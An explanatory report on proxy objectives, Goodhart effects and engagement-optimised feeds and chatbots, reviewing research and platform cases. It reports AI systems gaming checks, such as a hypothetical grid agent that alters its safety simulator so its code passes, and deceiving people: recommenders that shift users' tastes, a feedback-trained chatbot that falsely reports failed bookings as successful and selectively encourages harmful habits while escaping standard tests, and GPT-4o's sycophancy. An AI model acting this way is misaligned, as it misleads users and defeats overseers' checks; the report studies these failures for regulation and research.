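There are conditions under which more optimisation is always good, even with a poor proxy. Suppose that a video's proxy score is its true value plus an error, that the two are independent, and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same variance. A video that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points better. Half of the expected gain is real however hard you select. In general, the real share is

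variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

The videos the company chooses will never be as good as their scores, but it should still choose the highest score it can find. Gao and colleagues derive this formula and point out that it cannot explain their own curves, which eventually turn down.

The result is different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose one video in 1,000 has a glitch that gives it an enormous predicted watch time, regardless of its quality. An app that picks the best of 10 videos will choose a glitched one about 1% of the time. With 1,024 videos it will do so about 64% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always. Glitched videos are no better than average, so an app that picks from 10,000 does no better than one that picks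 at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error in the score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected items falls back to the average as the required score rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value keeps growing.

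They also show that limiting KL divergence, the usual safeguard in training, does not solve the problem. With heavy-tailed error, a model could behave normally except for very rare outputs with extremely high scores. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high while its divergence from the baseline stayed close to zero.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the optimised system is no better or worse than the baseline. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it reduces true value, possibly without limit. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the strong form appears when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the very top scores, a higher score then tends to mean a worse outcome.

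Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, to see which case applies in practice. One test was ambiguous, but overall the scores were consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. The best they found was so improbable that using it just 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of divergence for a tiny increase in average reward. These results are reassuring about those two models but less so about other proxies, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. Online popularity is a likely example, since a few posts get vastly more views than the rest, though this alone does not show that the error in a feed's objective is heavy-tailed.

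The assumption that error and value are independent is also doubtful. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks partly because it is misleading, so its error and its low value have the same cause. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both value and error have light tails. It also gives an example with heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation does occur.

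### Optimisers that leave people worse off than before

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Its example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing the number of outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which makes a huge blackout much more likely, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because nobody would have accepted its code.

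An engineer who spotted that trick could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many tricks to rule out in advance. They put a lower limit on how much information a safe objective must contain. The limit is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those the system could aim for. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, because the designer has to provide alternatives in case the first safe outcome proves impossible. If that chance is one in a million, the second factor is a million.

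The proof assumes that the system can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. This is a big assumption, since a system that has learned not to black out Paris would presumably infer that it shouldn't black out Lyon either. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms for later work. The proof also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. The theorem therefore describes a limit that present systems may be far from.

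The same paper has a more encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even an objective that carries very little information about what people want can produce a benefit, provided the system does not optimise it too hard. This lends some support to rules that limit optimisation, though the theorem doesn't specify where the limit should be.

Whether a system does harm depends on what you compare it with. Many theoretical papers compare it with the best possible system, but a mediocre feed may still be better than no feed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compares it with a world in which nobody deploys the agent, and calls anything worse than that detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but hardly catastrophic, so the paper adds a second reference point, which is roughly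 how things would be if the state of the world had no connection with human preferences. The closer an outcome comes to that point, the more catastrophic it is. Nobody has these values for real systems, but suppose life without the agent is worth 100 and the second reference point is 0. An agent that leaves people at 98 has done minor harm, such as breaking a vase, while one that leaves them at 20 has undone most of what made the world good for them.

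### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A regulator may not know a system's objective. The company may keep it secret, or training may have produced a system that pursues something its developers did not intend. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer a system's objective from its behaviour. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to something when doing so helps you predict what it will do.

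Maximum entropy goal-directedness is how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Because the system may pursue the goal imperfectly, you find the most random behaviour that would achieve each possible level of success, then use whichever predicts the system's actual choices best.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, and the average natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. A prediction of 50% for each direction averages −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

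The highest possible score depends on the number of options. For an app that picks one video out of 1,024, it is 6.93 nats, the same as the KL divergence above. An agent that takes five steps with four options at each has the same maximum, because 4⁵ is also 1,024. A high score can therefore reflect a large number of options, and it doesn't measure how much the choice matters. The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

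When the goal is unknown, the tester tries a whole class of possible goals and keeps the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. One example is a recommender suspected of trying to change its users' preferences. The answer depends on which goals the tester includes. If the class is too broad, it will contain the goal of doing exactly what the system did, which fits any system perfectly.

Newer work studies language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has. The evaluators first infer those abilities from small subtasks and then check whether the model applies them in a longer task. For instance, a model that can get an accurate estimate by taking many measurements may take only one. An ordinary test would record the poor result as a lack of skill rather than a failure to use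 it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, alters the environment to see whether the behaviour persists, and examines the model's internal representations. Examining the internals is useful because two systems with different goals can behave identically in a test, but it requires access that an outside inspector may not have.

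### What the numbers depend on

All these measures need a baseline, and there is rarely an obvious one. The video app's 10 bits come from a comparison with random choice, but the realistic alternative might be a feed in order of posting, or whatever a rival company would show. KL divergence has a particular problem when the baseline is a feed in order of posting. That feed always shows the same next item and gives every other item a probability of zero, so any feed that ever departs from it has infinite divergence. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to ignore solutions that seem obvious to them, and so judge a system against a reasonably intelligent person rather than against chance.

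The set of outcomes matters just as much. If the app first narrowed 1,048,576 videos down to 1,024 without losing the best one, showing that video could count as 10 bits, measured against the shortlist, or 20, measured against the full set. If you treat an evening of 100 such choices as a single outcome, the same app can score 1,000 bits. A company that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have an incentive to count each choice separately.

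An AI can also cause large side effects while scoring very low on optimisation power. In the LessWrong comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next toss. Half of the possible outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can never score more than 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then encloses the sun in solar panels to power endless checks that the coin is gone.

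Finally, measuring optimisation power requires knowing the objective. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then decides that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, the result counts as 30 bits of optimisation, because its probability was one in 2³⁰. Yudkowsky's answer is that attributing a goal is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. This test works for a chess program, because "it tries to win" predicts many of its moves. It is much harder to apply to a feed whose objective mixes dozens of signals and changes from week to week.

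Even supporters of the measure don't expect exact figures. Yudkowsky writes that nobody will be able to calculate them for most real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with. In the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant calls the measure "of little practical use", while another defends it against the complaint that it ignores the computing resources used. A regulator could still use rough comparisons. For example, it could ask a company to run its feed with and without personalised ranking and compare how far each version raises the metric the company is targeting.

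### Power, capability, compute, autonomy and reach

Capability, compute and autonomy tend to occur together with optimisation power, and people often use them as proxies for it. But each can be high when optimisation power is low.

| Feature | A case with a lot of it but little optimisation power |
|---|---|
| Capability | An expert-level model with no way to act on the world |
| Compute | A model that cost a fortune to train but failed to learn its task |
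| Autonomy | A robot that wanders about at random all day |
| Reach | An app that shows a billion people one randomly chosen video |

Optimisation power is most easily confused with capability, but it concerns what a system does achieve rather than what it could achieve. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines a related measure of potential, empowerment, which reflects how many distinct future states an agent could reliably bring about. An agent that could reach any of 1,024 states has 10 bits of empowerment even if it sits still.

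Circumstances can also change optimisation power while capability stays the same. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can suddenly achieve far more than Einstein without becoming any cleverer. A language model likewise gains optimisation power when a customer connects it to a payment system.

Compute can also understate optimisation power. A program that sorts videos by past clicks needs very little calculation, yet it picks one item out of thousands each time somebody opens the app. Its total effect is multiplied by the number of viewers, but a single choice scores 10 bits whether one person or a billion people see the result. A regulator who cares about total harm therefore has to count the people separately.

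## How engagement objectives go wrong in feeds and chatbots

The company behind a feed has to decide how much each kind of engagement is worth. A comment might count as much as ten likes, or thirty. These weights make up a large part of the feed's proxy objective, and changing them can transform what people see even if the rest of the software stays the same.

### How a feed ranks posts

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how the feed works on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. When a user opens the app, the software narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates, then predicts how she would respond to each one, including how long she would watch and whether she would like or share it. The predictions depend on the video, the time and place, and an "embedding", a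 long list of numbers that summarises her tastes, inferred from her past behaviour.

Next, the software multiplies each prediction by a weight, combines the results into one score per video, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to her phone. Her reactions become training data, so later predictions depend partly on what the feed has already shown her, and the software learns little about things it never shows.

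The platform chooses the weights to suit its business goals. If the weights are wrong, the feed can serve people badly even when every prediction is accurate. In the invented example below, the software ranks three posts for one user. Each post has two scores, which use the same predictions but different weights for likes, emoji reactions and long comments.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Chance of a long comment | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 30 |
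|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 40% | 4% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| An article about sleep | 20% | 5% | 3% | 0.28 | 1.35 |
| An attack on a politician | 5% | 10% | 6% | 0.21 | 2.35 |

With equal weights, the friend's photo comes first and the attack comes last, but the other weights reverse the order. Comments supply 1.80 of the attack's 2.35 points, although the user has only a 6% chance of writing one. An insult would earn as many points as a compliment.

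### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that the company's internal documents describe a point system for measuring success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30.

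Facebook also multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In the example above, tripling the points for friends would put the holiday photo back on top with 2.70 points, so the order depends on these multipliers as well as the basic weights.

Facebook's ranking algorithm had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* adds that staff proposed a lower value in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment and did not cut the weight until 2020, when it fell to 1.5 likes. In the example, that change alone would lower the attack's score only from 2.35 points to 2.00, still well ahead of the article's 1.18, because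 most of the attack's score comes from comments.

Zuckerberg presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research that interacting with people was better for them than passively watching videos, and expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The documents show another motive, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The change worked fairly well by those standards. In tests in August 2018, time on the site had fallen as expected, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

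Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Company researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it attracted comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. An outside report from 2019, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns. The weights therefore seem to have influenced what people wrote as well as which posts the feed selected.

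Much of this evidence is testimony from organisations with an interest in the matter. BuzzFeed, whose chief executive complained that the feed rewarded divisive posts, lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Facebook's spokesman also reasonably pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

Facebook's tests of one part of the formula, called "downstream MSI", are more informative. This part promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on or share it. In early tests, reducing its role for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it to other subjects. According to an employee's memo, he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

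### Showing people what they would not choose on reflection

A system optimised for engagement can select things that people respond to but would not endorse on reflection, such as an argument with a stranger that keeps them up until two in the morning. It can also change people so that they are easier to predict or engage. Better measures of satisfaction would help with the first problem but may not prevent the second, because the system could raise satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

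A ranking algorithm can do damage through selection even if it has no model of human psychology. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a simple news site to show how, for their paper *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Each participant saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right, clicked on one, and then said whether they would like or share it.

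The first experiment measured the ordinary habits of 432 people in the United States using lists of articles in random order. People preferred articles from their own side. They also clicked more on articles near the top. Each place up the list made a click about 9% more likely, so the top article was a bit more than twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. After clicking, about half of those with the most extreme views would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

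In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists of articles whose order changed as they clicked. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same ranking. The personalised version ranked articles separately for left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist participants, and gave one point for a click and another 100 for a like or share. People with extreme views therefore had much more influence over what the rest of their side saw. In this version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrists' choices did not change significantly.

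The participants saw the articles in a search-like list and were paid to take part, so they may have behaved differently from people scrolling at home. D'Ignazi and colleagues changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In their simulations, which closely matched the human results, both increased polarisation, but personalisation had the larger effect. The researchers measured only clicks, which are weaker evidence of harm than changes in attitudes or well-being.

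It is also hard to tell from clicks alone whether the selection was bad for anyone, because someone may sincerely prefer a partisan article. But the same person's choices shifted with the ranking rule, so clicks partly reflect the list and not only what the reader wants.

### Changing people to suit the system

A recommender trained to predict clicks can improve by learning people's tastes, but also by making those tastes more predictable or driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when software will learn to influence its users in these ways. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system would not learn to act on it, for example because its training counts only immediate results. They worry that engineers could accidentally expose the incentive by changing the training method.

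Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game. In each round a learner can either defect or cooperate, which loses it half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. A learner that maximises only its current-round score should defect, and under basic training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners cooperated, partly because those that had cooperated earlier were scoring higher when the method compared them.

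The same training method had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. It made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. This is a problem for regulators who classify systems by purpose, or even by stated objective, because two recommenders that share both can affect users differently depending on how engineers trained them.

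Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked how to tell whether a change in tastes is bad. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement at each step, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise it over a longer period. They scored the items that simulated users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They call the change in tastes under random recommendations "natural".

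| Recommender | Engagement, by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained to respect the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users ended up with things they would originally have found worthless. Training it to respect all three scores fixed most of this and reduced engagement by about 30%. None of the scores is a perfect standard. Someone who learns to love opera has also moved away from her original tastes, and Carroll and colleagues don't want a system designed to keep people from changing.

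Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a more exact test of manipulation. They imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations don't affect people's later preferences. If it would learn to recommend something different there, the real system is exploiting its influence over users. They call this user tampering.

In one simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and gets a reward for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. Seeing articles from the other side makes the user more partisan. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views, then showed them mostly right-wing articles that they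 were unlikely to click. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, since nothing it did could change them.

A much simpler strategy, which tried sources at random for a while and then stuck with the most popular one, earned similar rewards. The recommender still learned to polarise people each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. A company could therefore end up with a manipulative system without gaining much from it.

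All of these results on changing people's tastes come from models and simulations in which the researchers built in a way for recommendations to influence users. They show that ordinary training methods can find and exploit such an influence where it exists, but not how strong it is on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice.

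### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

In a field experiment on a Chinese video platform, the feed learned from its users in a way that defeated a safety measure. Between 29 April and 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign against late-night use, for which 28 celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the ranking software added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. The other 90% had the normal ranking.

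Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users, half from the treated group and half from the control group. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, a clip of less than 30 seconds, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. The overall increase amounts to a couple of minutes a day for the platform's typical user, who spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app. These averages include users who never got a reminder. Among people who saw one because of the experiment, night use rose by an estimated 93%.

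After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking bonus did not affect, stayed the same.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign worked as an accidental experiment by the recommender. Before it, the feed had shown some people few celebrity videos, so the recommender lacked data on how much those people liked them. Their response to the reminders supplied that data. After the campaign, treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sports and a smaller share of books and cars. The subjects that gained most were already common in the feeds of celebrity fans.

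The reminders may instead have worked as advertisements for celebrities. Luo and colleagues reply that people became more likely to watch recommended videos in nearly every category, including those that had little to do with celebrities. This makes advertising less likely to be the main cause but doesn't rule it out. They also expected the reminders to give the feed the most information about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

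On their interpretation, the feed discovered tastes that people already had, so the experiment is not evidence that recommenders manipulate preferences. Nobody measured whether users were worse off, and some may have liked the new videos. But the experiment does show that a feed can use an intervention against overuse as training data for increasing use. A regulator who required platforms to show bedtime reminders would need to check total use for several weeks afterwards, because this campaign would look like a success if judged by how many people saw the reminder.

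### Chatbots that learn to please

Developers of chatbots face a similar problem when they train on users' approval. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that made it extremely sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

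OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as being correct, safe and well liked. This resembles the weighted score in a feed, except that the weights shape the model's behaviour during training instead of ranking finished posts. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

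OpenAI's checks missed the sycophancy because several of them used similar standards. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behaviour with other people's, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later described this as "the wrong call".

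OpenAI called its explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode is strong evidence that a model can win approval in a test and still behave in ways its developer does not want, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

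Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, though only with simulated users. They started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the original model to give more answers like the ones with good ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

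Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a flight booking failed, for example, users could not see the error and gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who wanted encouragement.

In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded answers that encouraged their harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the background information it had about each person, and encouraged their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. An inspector reading 500 random conversations would expect only about ten to involve these users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this chatbot from the original model.

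The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced the harm in some settings and stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

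Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, and the models were tiny by today's standards. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of people give feedback that rewards harmful answers, which seems plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions. A chatbot that learns from its own users can adapt to each of them, whereas the evaluators in that study were a separate group, and the model had no information about their individual weaknesses.

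### Whose goals count

Some people would deny that engagement-maximising systems are misaligned. They would argue that the system delivers the engagement the company wants, so the software works as intended and any complaint about the result is a complaint about the company.

This objection fails for the GPT-4o update, which met a target OpenAI had set but didn't do what OpenAI wanted. The company's own guidelines discourage sycophancy, and it withdrew the update even though users in its test had liked it. Krueger and colleagues describe the same gap in a recommender that predicts clicks more accurately by changing its users. Its designers wanted it to become more accurate by making better predictions.

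The sleep campaign is less clear because the platform's stated aim was for people to go to bed, but it earned money when they stayed up.

In 2018 Facebook said it wanted to improve well-being, and an employee warned in an internal training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. If the new ranking weights made many users unhappy, the company had missed part of its own goal. By 2020, staff had reported the side effects and proposed a remedy, but Zuckerberg was unwilling to adopt it if that meant a significant loss of engagement. After that, it was harder to describe the problem as a mistake in the objective. In 2021 Facebook did begin to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political content, after deciding that in such sensitive areas the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

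The harm to users can be the same whether a developer has misdescribed its own goal or is getting what it wants at their expense. Both are alignment failures if the goals of users and society matter as well as the developer's, but they call for different remedies. In the first case, the developer has a reason to correct the mistake, so better testing may be enough. In the second, it has much less reason to change, and a regulator may have to give it one.

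Engagement contains some information about what users want, which isn't simply whatever a critic thinks is good for them. People don't usually watch hours of videos they find boring. But Facebook's surveys show that users can keep commenting on a feed while thinking it has got worse, so there is good reason to ask them directly as well. Engagement and surveys together would still leave out harm to everyone else. Some of the European parties that adapted to Facebook's new weights told the company they worried about the long-term effects on democracy, which could suffer even if every user was satisfied with their own feed.

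## What experiments show about recommender harms

Researchers can test part of that worry by changing the feeds of randomly chosen people and comparing their opinions and moods with those of people whose feeds stayed the same. Because chance decides who gets which feed, a difference between the groups is evidence that the feed caused it. A survey showing that heavy users are angrier is weaker evidence, since angry people may spend more time online.

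Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Other results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average.

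The results also depend on what the engagement-ranked feed is compared with. Some experiments compare it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Others compare it with a feed that researchers designed to be better. An engagement-ranked feed could do no worse than the chronological feed and still do worse than the one researchers designed.

### What engagement ranking selects

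*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, in which 806 users rated posts the algorithm had chosen for them and posts from their chronological feed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

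The audit also asked people whether they wanted to see each post. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same posts by these stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less hostile. It may also have become more one-sided, because many of the posts people didn't want were attacks on their own side.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two feeds again later in 2023, after Twitter had become X. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. It favoured conservative posts much more than liberal ones.

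These comparisons are strong evidence about what the ranking selects, because each person's two feeds come from the same moment. They don't show whether seeing a few more angry posts a day has any lasting effect on people.

### Switching the algorithm off

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months. The samples were 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

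People given a chronological feed used the platforms less and saw quite different posts, but their polarization, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not detectably change. Removing reshared posts or political advertisements in related experiments did not detectably change polarization either. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a group of the 23,377 Facebook users in their experiment. This made no measurable difference to the group's attitudes.

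If Facebook's ranking had a large effect on polarisation that faded within three months of changing the feed, experiments with samples this big would probably have detected it. This is a serious problem for the view that the ranking was keeping Americans polarised from day to day and that a simple change of settings would calm them down.

### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment on X without the company's help because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023 they paid people to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the study contains two experiments, one on turning the algorithm off and one on turning it on.

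The first involved 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and current-events questions. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

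The second involved 3,759 people who had been using the algorithmic feed. Switching to chronological order did not move their opinions back; the estimated change on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain this, because the group was three times as large as the first.

Neither switch changed affective polarization, party loyalty or well-being. The algorithm could therefore make people more conservative on particular issues without making them dislike the other party more. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties change less easily than opinions about the news, at least over a few weeks.

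It is less clear how much of this effect comes from maximising engagement. The algorithm promoted posts with many more likes, but the results also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner and the politics of the people who post there. An engagement-maximising feed on another platform might push opinions in a different direction, or not at all.

### Why switching off can miss an effect

Suppose a woman has used an algorithmic feed for five years and followed 40 activists it recommended. Researchers then give her a chronological feed for seven weeks and compare her with people who keep the algorithmic one. She still sees posts from the 40 activists and remembers what she learned from them. Because the comparison group has also used the algorithmic feed for five years, the experiment can detect the effect of seven more weeks of ranking but not the effect of those five years.

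Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. In chronological order, these people's feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would therefore have removed only part of its influence.

A chronological feed has its own faults. It showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram, though it reduced the uncivil language they saw on Facebook. If some of these changes made people more polarised and others made them less so, the average effect could be close to zero even though the feed affected both groups.

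Followed accounts may not fully explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were older and better educated than the others and used the site more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, may have made these people react differently to the algorithm. The null results of the Meta experiments are compatible with a large past effect on users' opinions and also with no effect, so they are not evidence of harm.

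### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Another approach is to keep the algorithm but change what it promotes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. Their browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers, moving posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content down for some people and up for others.

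After ten days, people who saw less hostile content felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder. This is good evidence that hostile content affects polarization in the short term, but it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

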